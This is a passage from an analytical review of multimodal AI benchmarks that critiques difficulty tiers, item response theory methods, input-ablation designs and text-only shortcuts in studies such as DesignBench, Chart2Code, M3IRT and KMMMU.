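Every model scored higher on easy tasks than on hard ones in generation, editing and repair, so the labels do track difficulty to some extent. The medium tier is less reliable. GPT-4o and the smaller Llama did better on hard edits than on medium ones, as did Claude 3.7 Sonnet on repairs and the smaller Pixtral on generation. In three other cases, a model did better on medium tasks than on easy ones. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, because splitting 111 repair tasks three ways leaves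 few tasks in each tier.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that difficulty affects generation moderately, editing more, and repair most of all. The table can't support this ranking. A fall of 0.10 in CLIP similarity can't be compared directly with a fall of 1.4 points in a judge's grade, because they have different units. Converting them to percentages doesn't help, because even unrelated web pages usually have fairly high CLIP similarity, so half the maximum on CLIP is a much worse result than half marks from a judge. The percentages also don't consistently fit the conclusion. Claude's score falls by 12% between easy and hard generation but by only 4% between easy and hard repair. Finally, nobody has shown that the step from a 10-line fix to a 30-line fix is as big as the step from a small screenshot to a large one.

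Another problem in the current version of the paper is that its table and text give different scores. The table gives hard generation scores of 0.51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.43 for GPT-4o, while the text beside it still reports 0.69 to 0.73 for the top models, which are the scores in the older table above. Xiao and colleagues evidently changed the sorting rule and the table but didn't update the text.

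Claude's hard score is now 0.22 lower, which is more than twice the gap between easy and hard under the old rule. The new rule is the obvious cause, but it may not be the only one, because it is unclear which outputs the tier scores cover. In the first version, Qwen2.5-VL 7B scores at least 0.52 in every generation tier, yet its main results work out to an average of only 0.26 over the 430 generation tasks. An overall average can't be lower than every tier's average, so the two tables must cover different sets of outputs.

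### Chart2Code's levels

Other benchmarks rank whole types of task by difficulty instead of sorting individual tasks. *From Charts to Code* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Chart2Code, a benchmark of 2,186 tasks in which a model writes Python code to draw a chart. In level 1 (863 tasks), the model reproduces a chart from a picture, sometimes with new data. In level 2 (1,010 tasks), it makes changes, such as using a different type of chart or adding a trend line. In level 3 (313 tasks), it turns a long raw table into the chart that the user describes. The tables come from 71 Excel files that average 2,647 lines, and the longest has 30,427.

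The execution rate is the share of generated programs that run without error. The chart score below is an AI judge's rating, from 0 to 100, of how closely the chart matches the reference. This score evidently covers only programs that ran, because models whose programs all failed have no score.

| Model | Execution rate (%): level 1* | level 2 | level 3 | Chart score: level 1* | level 2 | level 3 |
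|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.5 | 97.2 | 30.0 | 45.4 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1 | 96.0 | 20.1 | 43.7 | 33.0 | 16.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.5 | 90.2 | 46.7 | 32.4 | 25.4 | 16.6 |
| Seed-1.6-VL | 82.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 | 26.2 | 17.4 | 25.8 |
| Seed-1.5-VL | 87.3 | 60.2 | 10.9 | 26.4 | 18.3 | 22.9 |

\* Tasks that supply only the picture, without new data.

The change from level 1 to level 2 is fairly easy to interpret, because level 2 reuses charts from level 1 and adds an instruction. Execution rates fall a little for the best models, and chart scores fall for all five, so editing a chart seems harder than copying it.

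Gemini 3 Pro's execution rate drops from 97% at level 2 to 30% at level 3. Tang and colleagues conclude that success in running code declines steeply as tasks become more complex, but they also say that the low rates at level 3 are mainly due to inputs that exceed the maximum length the models accept. The level 3 execution rate therefore largely measures how much text a model can accept. Raising that limit would increase the rate even if the model became no better at charts.

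Gemini 3 Pro and both Seed models also drew more accurate charts at level 3 than at level 2, counting only the programs that ran. Those programs probably belong to the shorter tables, so the scores don't prove that level 3 is easy. But they are hard to reconcile with the statement by Tang and colleagues that visual accuracy collapses at this level. If failed programs count as zero, Gemini's chart score falls from 32.5 to 10.8, entirely because of programs that didn't run.

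A different method would order the levels differently. The reference programs average 85 lines at level 2 and 69.5 at level 3, and the instructions at level 3 are less than half as long as those at level 2. DesignBench's rule for repairs would therefore rank the long tables as the easiest level. A human programmer would probably agree in many cases, because they would look at the column headings and write code to open the file instead of reading 30,000 rows. A model that can use tools could do the same.

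Output limits also distort results at level 2. The 38-billion-parameter version of InternVL-3.5 had an execution rate of 84% when reproducing charts from pictures but only 4% when editing them, while the 8-billion-parameter version reached 38% on edits. A program that is cut off partway usually won't run, and the larger model was, according to Tang and colleagues, one of the few whose answers exceeded the 4,096-token output limit to any notable extent.

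Tang and colleagues also had people choose easy, medium and hard subsets of 30 tasks within each level. Scores generally fell from easy to hard at levels 1 and 2, but almost every model did badly on all three subsets at level 3. Comparing subsets within a level tests difficulty better than comparing levels, because the kind of work stays the same. One would expect the flat results at level 3 if something all the tasks share, such as the length of the tables, makes models fail regardless of how the tasks differ.

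### Difficulty estimated from models' answers

The most direct way to find out what models find hard is to count how many of them fail each task. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, refines this count. It estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, using only a table of right and wrong answers. Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*, start from the common two-parameter version:

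P(correct) = sigmoid(a(θ − b)), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty, measured on the same scale. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The discrimination, a, controls how sharply that chance rises with ability. A computer searches for the values of θ, a and b that make the observed answers most probable.

Suppose three models with abilities 0, 1 and 2 attempt three tasks.

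| Task | Weak model (θ = 0) | Middle model (θ = 1) | Strong model (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: b = 1, a = 2 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| B: b = 1, a = 0.5 | 38% | 50% | 62% |
| C: b = −2, a = 2 | 98% | 99.8% | 99.97% |

Tasks A and B have the same average success rate of 50%, so a simple count of failures would put them in the same tier. But A separates the weak model from the strong one much better than B does. Fisher information measures how much we can learn about a model's ability from a task, and in this statistical model it equals a²P(1 − P). For the middle model it is 1 for task A, about 0.06 for B and 0.01 for C. Task C is saturated for that model, so it would take about a hundred tasks like C to learn as much about its ability as from one task like A.

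The ability and difficulty estimates have no fixed zero. Adding 1 to all of them leaves the predictions unchanged, so a difficulty b above 1 marks a task as hard only within one set of models and tasks. If a benchmark sorts its tasks by how often models fail them, those same models are certain to do worse on the hard tier, so using their scores as evidence for the tiers is circular. The builders need to test the tiers on models that were not used to sort the tasks.

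The more able of two models is often worse at some tasks, but a single θ also implies that it has the better chance on every task. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 of 21 abilities but trailed Qwen 3.8 Max on colour perception. But models also share many weaknesses. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified the causes of 8,573 failed attempts at intuitive visual tasks. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the failures had the same cause. So a difficulty estimate from one group of models will probably be useful for another, if only as an average.

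For tasks with pictures, Uebayashi and colleagues split the difficulty into parts:

b = b₀ − s₁b₁ − s₂b₂ − s₁s₂b₁₂

The switch s₁ is 1 if the model receives the picture and 0 if not, and s₂ does the same for the text. The term b₁ is how much the picture alone makes the task easier, b₂ is how much the text alone does, and b₁₂ is the extra help from having both. Suppose two tasks both have a b₀, the difficulty with neither input, of 3. In the first, b₂ is 2.7 and the other terms are zero, so only the text makes the task easier. In the second, b₁₂ is 2.7 and the other terms are zero, so neither input helps without the other. Both tasks have a difficulty of 0.3 when the model receives everything, but only the second tests whether it can combine a picture with text. Ability and discrimination are split in the same way.

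To fit these terms, the researchers need answers given with both inputs, with each input alone and with neither, though some answers can be missing. Uebayashi and colleagues tested the method with 24 models on three benchmarks, after making half the questions bad by swapping in the wrong pictures or texts. The method then chose a tenth of the questions, which nearly reproduced the original ranking of the models. This selection contained less than half as many bad questions as the selections made by existing methods. But such swaps are crude defects, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how the method handles subtle ones, such as a wrong reference answer.

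### What people find hard and what models find hard

Annotators' difficulty labels describe how hard tasks are for people, which may not match how hard they are for models. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) makes this objection to well-known text benchmarks such as MATH, a collection of mathematics problems in five difficulty levels. Most studies that have measured the mismatch also use text, so they are only a rough guide to tasks with pictures.

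In mathematics, human difficulty ratings agree moderately with model performance. *RIDE* (2025) found that models' average accuracy tended to fall as human ratings of problem difficulty rose (Spearman correlation −0.52). Difficulty estimated from the answers of 35 models using item response theory agreed with the ratings about equally well. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found that median estimated difficulty in a 500-problem subset of MATH generally rose from level 1 to level 5, with exceptions including level 1 in geometry. The estimates spread out more at the higher levels, so those labels indicate difficulty less precisely.

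*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that, on most of its datasets, difficulty estimated from models' answers had little or no positive correlation with human-based measures. In MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects, the correlations were mostly absent or negative. A plausible reason is that people find exam questions hard in subjects they never studied, such as law or biology, while a language model has been trained on text about all the subjects. The number of reasoning steps and the length of the question correlated somewhat better with the model-based estimates on some datasets.

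*HUME* (2025) compared the performance of people and models on whole tasks, which should reduce the noise from individual questions. It found a correlation of 0.52 across 19 combinations of text task and language, but with so few combinations, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. If it is about 0.5, the task that people do worse on would also be the harder one for models in roughly two out of three random pairs. Models would then score lower on average in a hard tier than in an easy one, but many individual tasks would still be in the wrong tier.

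*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) compared models' estimates of how hard exam questions were with students' actual results and found a poor match. Benchmark builders therefore may not be able to save money by asking a model to predict what people find hard. The models' difficulty estimates were too low and too close together, and larger models weren't reliably better. The models also agreed with one another more than with the students, so a vote among several models would mostly repeat the same mistake.

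People and models sometimes find the same things difficult. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) changed one word in each of a set of everyday problems about cause and effect so that the correct answer changed too, and people and models made similar errors. People who got a question wrong were far more likely to get it wrong again on a second showing, so carelessness alone doesn't explain their errors.

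Models can fall far behind people on questions about pictures, as GPT-5 did against human experts on FullFront's perception questions. The reverse happens on broad academic exams. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that language models now score above 90% on MMLU, which covers far more subjects than any one person has studied.

These gaps can close quickly. SimpleBench has over 200 text questions, many of them trick questions, designed to be easier for people than for models. Nine people averaged 83.7%, and Claude Fable reached 81.9%. The SimpleBench team has since crossed out the statement on its website that people outperform every tested model.

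### Unsolved, broken and saturated tasks

Before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra to *HumanSightBench*, all eight models had failed 461 of its 2,876 items in all three runs. Item response theory can't rank these items from the answers alone, because a higher difficulty estimate always fits the failures slightly better. The estimate therefore rises without limit unless the statistician adds another assumption.

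The study takes these items as a sign that very different models share weaknesses. That is plausible, but a wrong reference answer would produce the same pattern. When the MMGist team reviewed 695 items that no model had solved, they found that 27.8% were defective, so the hardest tier of a benchmark most needs human review.

A wrong reference answer can show up in the scores if some models match it. Weak models sometimes guess the wrong answer and get credit, while strong models give the right one and are marked wrong. Success then falls as ability rises, which would require a negative value of the discrimination parameter a. The standard statistical model that Uebayashi and colleagues describe allows only positive values, so it can't represent this pattern and the item looks merely uninformative.

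Easy tiers become saturated as models improve. Tang and colleagues built Chart2Code partly because GPT-4o already scored over 82 on an earlier chart benchmark, ChartMimic. Builders can replace the tasks in a saturated tier or make the existing ones more demanding.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions are in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, which leaves almost no room to compare them. The same five scored 80.5% to 92.4% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. Part of the drop is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time will succeed on four independent tries in a row only 89% of the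 time. But someone who wants to automate a routine job needs to know the lower figure.

### Tasks chosen because models failed them

Some benchmarks are designed to be hard for current models. For Humanity's Last Exam, nearly a thousand experts wrote questions that required graduate-level knowledge, and the organizers tried each one on leading models and rejected it if a model answered correctly. The University of Sydney (2026) points out that this explains why the first scores were so low when models were scoring above 90% on other popular tests. The low scores at launch therefore showed that the filter had worked, but they didn't measure how often those models would fail on expert questions in general, because the questions they could answer had been removed.

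Kelly and colleagues used a milder filter, keeping a starting question only if at least one of five models made at least one mistake in four tries. The models were GPT-5.5, two versions of Gemini 3.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Claude Opus 4.7. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple, that ordinary people could solve it, and that a failure would look absurd.

A question passes the filter if the five models make at least one mistake in twenty tries in all, so a question they almost always get right can pass by chance. If every model is right 99% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. At 97% accuracy, it is 46%. Questions that the models never get wrong cannot pass. The filter therefore favours questions that models answer inconsistently, and the benchmark sets out to measure that inconsistency. The gap between success on a single try and success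 on repeated tries is real for these questions, but it is probably larger than it would be for a random sample of easy ones.

Similarly, the finding that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception doesn't show that 73% of the mistakes in everyday use are visual. Kelly and colleagues started with mistakes that people had shared on social media, and they kept questions where they could find a failure. The share of visual mistakes depends partly on how many visual questions entered the test this way.

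Selection also makes comparisons between models less fair. The filter chose questions that its five models got wrong, sometimes by bad luck, but it did not select for the failures of models from other companies. Newer models avoid this direct penalty, but they may share weaknesses with an older model from the same company. The builders could check for unfairness by writing new questions of the same kind, without filtering them, and seeing whether the models rank in the same order.

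## What is learned by changing the inputs a model receives?

A context ablation compares results on the same task before and after testers remove or replace one input, whereas a difficulty tier compares results across different tasks. Keeping everything else the same is hard, because removing an input can also remove part of the task, or even the question.

### Four conditions and one formula

A question about a picture has two inputs, the text and the picture, so a complete ablation has four conditions: both inputs, the text alone, the picture alone, and neither. With neither, a multiple-choice test still supplies the answer options, so the model can guess. Suppose a model gets these accuracies on questions with four options:

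| | Without the picture | With the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Without the text | 25% | 35% |
| With the text | 45% | 80% |

The text alone raises accuracy 20 points above guessing, and the picture alone raises it 10. If the two gains simply added up, the model would score 55% with both. It scores 80%, and the extra 25 points are the interaction:

interaction = both − text − image + neither = 80 − 45 − 35 + 25 = 25

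Adding the picture raises the score by 35 points when the model also has the text, but by only 10 when it doesn't. A tester who ran only the full and text-only conditions would find the 35-point gain but couldn't tell how much of it depends on having the text as well.

An interaction averaged over a whole test can hide what individual questions require. Suppose half the questions need both the picture and the text, while either one is enough for the other half. A perfect model that guesses when it lacks information would score 25% with neither input, 62.5% with either one alone, and 100% with both. The interaction is 100 − 62.5 − 62.5 + 25 = 0, even though half the questions need both inputs.

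The formula's result also depends on the scale. Accuracies of 25% with neither input, 80% with text alone, 35% with the picture alone and 88% with both give an interaction of −2 percentage points. But a model that already scores 80% has little room to improve. Statisticians often convert each accuracy p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. In log-odds, the same accuracies give a positive interaction of 0.13. A small interaction is therefore weak evidence that two inputs help or hinder each other.

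### DesignBench with the picture, the code and both

The table gives the AI judge's grades from the input comparison that Xiao and colleagues ran on DesignBench's edit and repair tasks.

| Model | Edit: picture | code | both | Repair: picture | code | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.68 | 8.43 | 8.43 | 5.81 | 6.70 | 6.85 |
| GPT-4o | 7.37 | 8.40 | 8.43 | 5.70 | 6.53 | 6.40 |
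| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.64 | 8.41 | 8.51 | 5.47 | 6.67 | 6.25 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 4.96 | 7.49 | 6.44 | 3.79 | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 2.54 | 6.33 | 4.91 | 3.67 | 4.90 | 3.83 |
| Pixtral 124B | 7.64 | 8.57 | 8.46 | 5.38 | 6.55 | 6.58 |
| Pixtral 12B | 6.20 | 7.68 | 7.76 | 4.81 | 6.22 | 5.93 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 4.77 | 8.23 | 8.24 | 5.32 | 6.23 | 6.27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 1.81 | 2.99 | 3.03 | 1.47 | 1.52 | 1.31 |
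| **Mean** | 5.62 | 7.39 | 7.13 | 4.60 | 5.63 | 5.36 |

Every model scored higher with the code alone than with the picture alone on both tasks, though the difference was very small for Qwen2.5-VL 7B on repairs. Adding the picture to the code raised the grade in 8 of the 18 comparisons, and never by more than 0.15. It lowered the larger Llama's grade for edits from 7.49 to 6.44, and the smaller Llama's by even more. These two models account for the whole fall in the average for edits, since the other seven averaged 7.53 with the code alone and 7.55 with both. On repairs, six of the nine models did worse when the picture was added.

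Xiao and colleagues infer that code gives models more semantic information than a picture does, but comparing the two inputs can't establish this, because the model's task also changes. According to the instructions for their released software, image mode supplies only the original picture, and the model still has to return code for the page. To make a button blue, for example, it must first rebuild the whole page.

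These models often fail to rebuild pages. Of the Angular pages Claude 3.7 Sonnet built from pictures, 69% compiled, compared with 91% of those it edited with both inputs. The two tasks use different pages, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how a model could understand a requested change perfectly and still get a low grade. Surprisingly, Claude, Gemini and the larger Pixtral scored above 7.6 on edits from the picture alone, which the judge's scale counts as good. The judge may deduct little for errors in parts of the page that the user didn't mention.

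A fairer comparison would use a task that doesn't involve writing a page. DesignBench already has models name the type of fault on each page in the repair task. Running that test once with the picture alone and once with the code alone would show which is more useful for identifying the fault.

The comparison between code alone and code plus the picture is sounder, because the model receives the same code each time. But a browser computes the picture from the code, so the picture contains very little that the code doesn't. The picture can still save the model from working out where everything will end up on the page. That should help most in repairs, where the fault may be that one box covers another. Since the picture rarely helped even there, the repair results are the best support for another of the paper's conclusions, that models make too little use of visual information.

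A control that supplied the code with a screenshot of an unrelated page would make this stronger. If the grade stayed the same, the model would be ignoring the picture. If it fell, the model would be using the picture, but might still gain nothing from the right one. The released software also has a repair mode that supplies the picture and the code and highlights the target area. Comparing this mode with the ordinary one would show how much of the difficulty lies in finding the fault, but the published comparison covers only the picture alone, the code alone, and both together.

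DesignBench has no condition that withholds both inputs, so nobody can compute the interaction between them. Such a condition would probably make little sense for a repair task, since the model would have no page to repair.

### When repeating information hurts

*Compose and Fuse* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle repeated information, using puzzles simple enough to control completely. For example, given the fact "Bob is curious" and the rule that curious people are purple, a model must work out what follows about Bob. The rules and the question are always text, but the facts can appear as a sentence, a simple diagram or synthetic speech. The researchers tested four small models, with 5.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 four-option puzzles in each condition.

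When the same fact appeared in all three media, the models averaged 90.7%, which was 9.7 points better than with the diagram alone and 10.9 better than with speech alone, but 5.7 points worse than with text alone. As with the Llamas in DesignBench, the average hides a split. Baichuan-Omni-1.5 and Phi-4 Multimodal lost 11 to 13 points compared with text alone, while Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o changed by less than one. When each medium supplied a different fact, any one of which was enough to solve the puzzle, the average rose to 98.7%, slightly above text alone. So an extra input is more likely to help if it provides another way to reach the answer than if it repeats the text.

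The same study changed the medium in which facts were presented while keeping the logic of the puzzles the same, so differences in scores came from the medium. When all the facts, including some irrelevant ones, were in one medium, the models averaged 94.5% with text, 74.7% with speech and 65.3% with diagrams. Wang and colleagues found that models recognized the facts reliably, so misreading may not explain the lower score with diagrams. Asking the models to identify the facts first and reason afterwards restored performance. The researchers conclude that models have trouble recognizing facts and reasoning about them in one step.

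Another of their comparisons changed two things at once. They spread a chain of facts, each leading to the next, over the three media, and accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points on average. But the baseline contained only the last fact in the chain, so the drop could come from the additional facts as well as from the change of medium. A chain written entirely in text would have been a better baseline.

### M3IRT and the questions that need both inputs

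M3IRT, the method that Uebayashi and colleagues developed from item response theory, estimates how much each question depends on having both inputs. In its formula for difficulty, this is b₁₂, the amount by which having both lowers the base difficulty b₀ beyond what each input does alone. The method also estimates how good each model is at combining inputs, by splitting ability into matching parts with the same switches, s₁ for the picture and s₂ for the text:

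θ(s) = θ₀ + s₁θ₁ + s₂θ₂ + s₁s₂θ₁₂

θ₀ is the model's base ability with neither a picture nor text. A picture adds θ₁, text adds θ₂, and having both also adds θ₁₂. All the parts lie between zero and a shared upper limit.

A simpler version, M2IRT, puts this ability and the difficulty into the usual formula, sigmoid(a(θ − b)). If the discrimination a stays the same in all four conditions, applying the interaction formula to the log-odds cancels nearly everything and leaves

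a(θ₁₂ + b₁₂)

In one example, a question has a = 1, b₀ = 3 and b₁₂ = 2, a model has θ₀ = 1 and θ₁₂ = 1, and all other parameters are zero. With neither input or only one, θ − b is 1 − 3 = −2, which gives a 12% chance of success. With both inputs, θ − b is 2 − 1 = 1, which gives a 73% chance. The interaction in log-odds is 1 + 2 + 2 − 2 = 3, of which 1 comes from the model and 2 from the question.

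M3IRT gives each question a separate weight for each of the four abilities instead of adding the abilities up first, so one question can depend heavily on a model's ability with text and another on its ability with pictures. The printed formula puts a minus sign in front of three of the abilities, which would predict that more able models do worse. This is probably a misprint, because the method gives low ability estimates to weak models such as Claude 3 Haiku.

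Once a computer has found the values that best fit the answers, it can choose a short test for a new model. M2IRT picks the question with the most Fisher information about the model's ability, then updates its estimate and picks again. M3IRT estimates four abilities, so it records the information in a four-by-four matrix and picks the question that most increases the matrix's determinant. Roughly, this favours questions that reduce the uncertainty about all four abilities together.

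In the experiment where half the questions were bad, the researchers used 900 original questions from MMMU, 1,000 from MathVista (mathematics problems with figures) and 1,000 from SEED-Bench (general questions about images). A third of the bad questions had the wrong picture, a third had the wrong text, and in the rest the picture, text and answer options all came from different questions. In each run the researchers treated one model as new and used the other models' answers to select questions for it. The table shows the results when they selected 10% of the questions. The rank correlation measures how closely the resulting order of the models matches their order on the original benchmark.

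| | Rank correlation: M2IRT | M3IRT | ordinary IRT | random choice | Bad questions: M2IRT | M3IRT | ordinary IRT | random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 3.8% | 9.1% | 32% | 31% |
| MathVista | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.1% | 5.4% | 27% | 29% |
| SEED-Bench | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 4.5% | 14% | 31% | 34% |

Both versions clearly avoid bad questions, but they are less consistent at ranking models. On MathVista, M3IRT ranks models only slightly better than random selection does, and M2IRT ranks them worse, even though it selects the lowest share of bad questions in the table. The last column is also odd, because if half the questions were bad, a random selection should contain about 50% bad questions, not 29% to 34%. Either the pool or the count must differ from the description.

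On a fourth benchmark, which uses two-option questions, both versions again selected fewer bad questions than their rivals but reproduced the original ranking less well. Uebayashi and colleagues suspect that this benchmark contains many poor questions of its own, which distort its ranking. They may be right, but M3IRT was developed on the premise that multimodal benchmarks in general are full of questions with shortcuts. If so, agreement with the original ranking is questionable evidence on the other three benchmarks too.

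The estimates for individual models need even more caution. On MMMU, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B has the highest estimated total ability, ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4.1 comes first on SEED-Bench but ranks well below GPT-4o mini on MathVista. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimates on MMMU are 4.0 for text, apparently the upper limit, and zero for combining inputs. When estimates fall at the ends of the permitted range like this, the data often don't determine them well, so the zero is weak evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't combine a picture with a question.

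Uebayashi and colleagues also checked whether people benefit more from having both inputs on questions with a high b₁₂. Nine crowd workers answered 200 questions from each benchmark. The correlation was about 0.35 on SEED-Bench, below 0.1 on MMMU and slightly negative on MathVista. The MathVista result may reflect the workers more than the method, because they got only 23% of the questions right with both inputs and did better on average with just one, which suggests that many were guessing.

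A high b₁₂ doesn't mean that a question requires difficult reasoning, either. One SEED-Bench question with a high b₁₂ asks how many people in a picture are wearing black. A model needs the picture to see the people and the text to know what to count. Almost any question about a picture requires both, because removing the text removes the question.

### Removing the question

In multiple-choice tests, the answer options can reveal what the question is. Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, measured this effect with PoVisLE, a benchmark of 2,366 questions about Polish culture and language, based on 1,117 pictures. In one condition they removed the question but kept the picture and any answer options, and in another they removed the picture but kept the question.

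A model got credit for a multiple-choice question only if it picked the right answer in every rotation of the options. Random guessing would succeed 0.4% of the time.

| Multiple-choice accuracy (%) | Everything | Without the question | Without the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, with reasoning | 65.9 | 56.0 | 29.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 64.1 | 51.8 | 24.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5 | 47.7 | 24.0 |
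| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.3 | 53.0 | 4.4 |

Claude Sonnet 5 lost only about 8 points without the question. This could happen if, for example, a picture shows a plate of dumplings and only one of the four options is a kind of dumpling. To try to prevent this, the builders gave models the pictures and options without the questions while writing the benchmark, and reviewed any question that the models answered correctly more than about 60% of the time. They replaced wrong options with more plausible ones, added options or made the question open-ended.

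Without the question, every model tested this way inevitably scored zero on the open questions, while accuracy on yes-or-no questions stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. Kołos and colleagues average the three formats, so the overall scores of 31% to 36% without the question depend mostly on how many formats supply options. Comparisons of this kind between benchmarks need to keep the format the same.

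PoVisLE also lacks a condition with neither input, in which the model would see only the options. For Qwen, the other three results give 65.9 − 56.0 − 29.1 = −19.2, so the interaction is negative unless the model would score above 19.2% from the options alone. For Claude, they give 61.3 − 53.0 − 4.4 = 3.9, so the interaction is positive whatever the missing score is. The two models score within five points on the full test, and nearly all the difference between these sums comes from their scores without the picture. Qwen may keep the same guess as the options rotate, while Claude may change its guess or decline to make one. An interaction computed from these results would partly measure how each model guesses.

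### Replacing an input

Testers can avoid some of these problems by changing the form of an input instead of removing it. Suppose a geometry problem states in words that an angle is 40°, and the diagram doesn't label the angle. Deleting the sentence makes the problem unsolvable. Moving the 40° to the diagram keeps it solvable and tests whether the model can find the number there. But each kind of replacement still changes something besides the form.

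| Change | What stays the same | What else can change |
|---|---|---|
| A caption replaces the picture | The question and any options | The caption may omit the detail that matters or give away the answer |
| Extracted text replaces the picture | The question and, if the extraction works, the words in the picture | Layout, shapes and colours disappear |
| The question appears inside the picture | The wording of the question | The model has to read print, whose size and sharpness affect the result |
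| A fact moves from the text into the diagram | The problem and its answer | The model has to find the fact and connect it to the right part of the diagram |
| The question moves from text to a picture, and the options from pictures to text | The content that the model has to match | Four pictures may be harder to tell apart than four words, and the number of pictures changes |

Results from replacing a picture with a caption are especially hard to interpret. If a model does as well with the caption as with the picture, it may not have needed any visual information, or the person who wrote the caption may have already picked out what it needed from the picture. The tester can make the second explanation less likely by having someone write the caption without knowing the question, but that caption is also more likely to miss the relevant detail.

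Chart2Code seems to include an experiment of this kind. In some of its level 1 tasks, the model receives new data to plot in the style of the reference chart, either as text or as a picture of a table. All five of the companies' models that Tang and colleagues tested drew less accurate charts when the data came as a picture. The chart score fell by 2.9 points for Seed-1.6-VL, 7.9 for Gemini 3 Pro and 15.2 for Seed-1.5-VL.

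However, these conditions evidently use different tasks, so some of the fall in scores may come from harder charts. The execution rates are consistent with 36 tasks that supply data as text and 108 that supply it as a picture. Adding the 719 tasks that supply no data gives the level's total of 863. With only 36 tasks in the text condition, a single program that fails to run lowers a model's execution rate by 2.8 points.

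Chance can't explain the largest drops. InternVL-3-38B, for example, produced 31 working programs out of 36 when the data came as text, but only 39 out of 108 when it came as a picture. But with the data as a picture, the model also has to handle two pictures instead of one. The two LLaVA-OneVision models, which already did badly with data as text, produced no working programs with a second picture. Supplying the same 108 tables as text would show how much of the loss comes from the form of the data.

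*TRIAD* (Wu, Ju and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for systems that search for images and products, came closer to changing only the form. A typical request supplies a picture of a scarf and asks for a similar one that is blue and has no pattern. Removing either the picture or the text made the results worse, as expected, since the picture shows the scarf and the text contains the changes. The more informative comparison keeps both inputs and spreads the request over a conversation of two or three turns, while the reference product, the final wishes and the correct results stay the same.

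Systems did worse with a conversation than with a single-message request in 39 of 40 comparisons, which covered 20 configurations in fashion and cars. They were scored by mean average precision, which reaches 1 when all the correct products come first in the list. On fashion, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B's score fell from 0.51 to 0.45, and the 2-billion-parameter version's fell from 0.44 to 0.21. Wu and colleagues also rescored the single-message requests on the same products used for the conversations, and the overall drop remained, so a harder set of wrong answers wasn't the cause.

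Most of the loss came from conversations in which the user changed their mind, for instance by asking for orange and later for blue. Spreading the same wishes over several turns without changing any of them caused a smaller loss. Giving systems only the last message instead of the whole conversation made their results worse in all 22 comparisons, because the earlier turns also contained wishes that the user still had.

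## How much can models answer without the image?

If a model does well when given only the text, part of its normal score does not depend on the images.

A model may not need the image if the wording of the question gives the answer away, as when a question about a chest X-ray mentions a fever and a cough and one option is pneumonia. General knowledge may also be enough. A model asked for the colour of the bananas in a photograph will usually be right if it answers yellow. In a multiple-choice test, a model may be able to rule out options, for instance because three of the four lengths listed for a bridge are impossible. A model may also have seen the question and its answer in training.

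*KMMMU* (Lee, Son et al., 2026) contains 3,466 illustrated questions from Korean qualification exams, civil service tests and academic olympiads. On a subset of 627 especially hard questions, removing the pictures cut Gemini 3 Flash's score from 45.2% to 20.4% and GPT-5 mini's from 21.3% to 9.8%. Lee and colleagues then read the 60 questions that GPT-5 mini had answered correctly without a picture. In some, the text already stated the conditions that decided the answer, and the picture only illustrated them. In others, the model could rely on knowledge of the field, eliminate options, or infer the answer from the form of the options or from how such diagrams usually look. Some of the 60 are probably lucky guesses, since most KMMMU questions are multiple-choice and random guessing among four options would get about 157 of the 627 right.

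KMMMU's questions depend on their pictures partly because of how Lee and colleagues chose them. They started with about 68,000 questions and discarded any that one of four multimodal models answered correctly when given the picture. A model that can answer a question from the text alone will usually also get it right with the picture, so this filter also removed most of the text shortcuts that those four models could find.

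Exposure to the questions during training is harder to detect. Lee and colleagues gave three models the first 35% of a question with its picture and asked them to complete the text, which a model might be able to do if it had memorized the exam. Gemini 3 Flash's continuations averaged no more than 19 out of 100 for faithfulness on any type of exam. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Pro mostly refused to continue, and a refusal doesn't show whether a model has memorized the text.

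### The Mirage study

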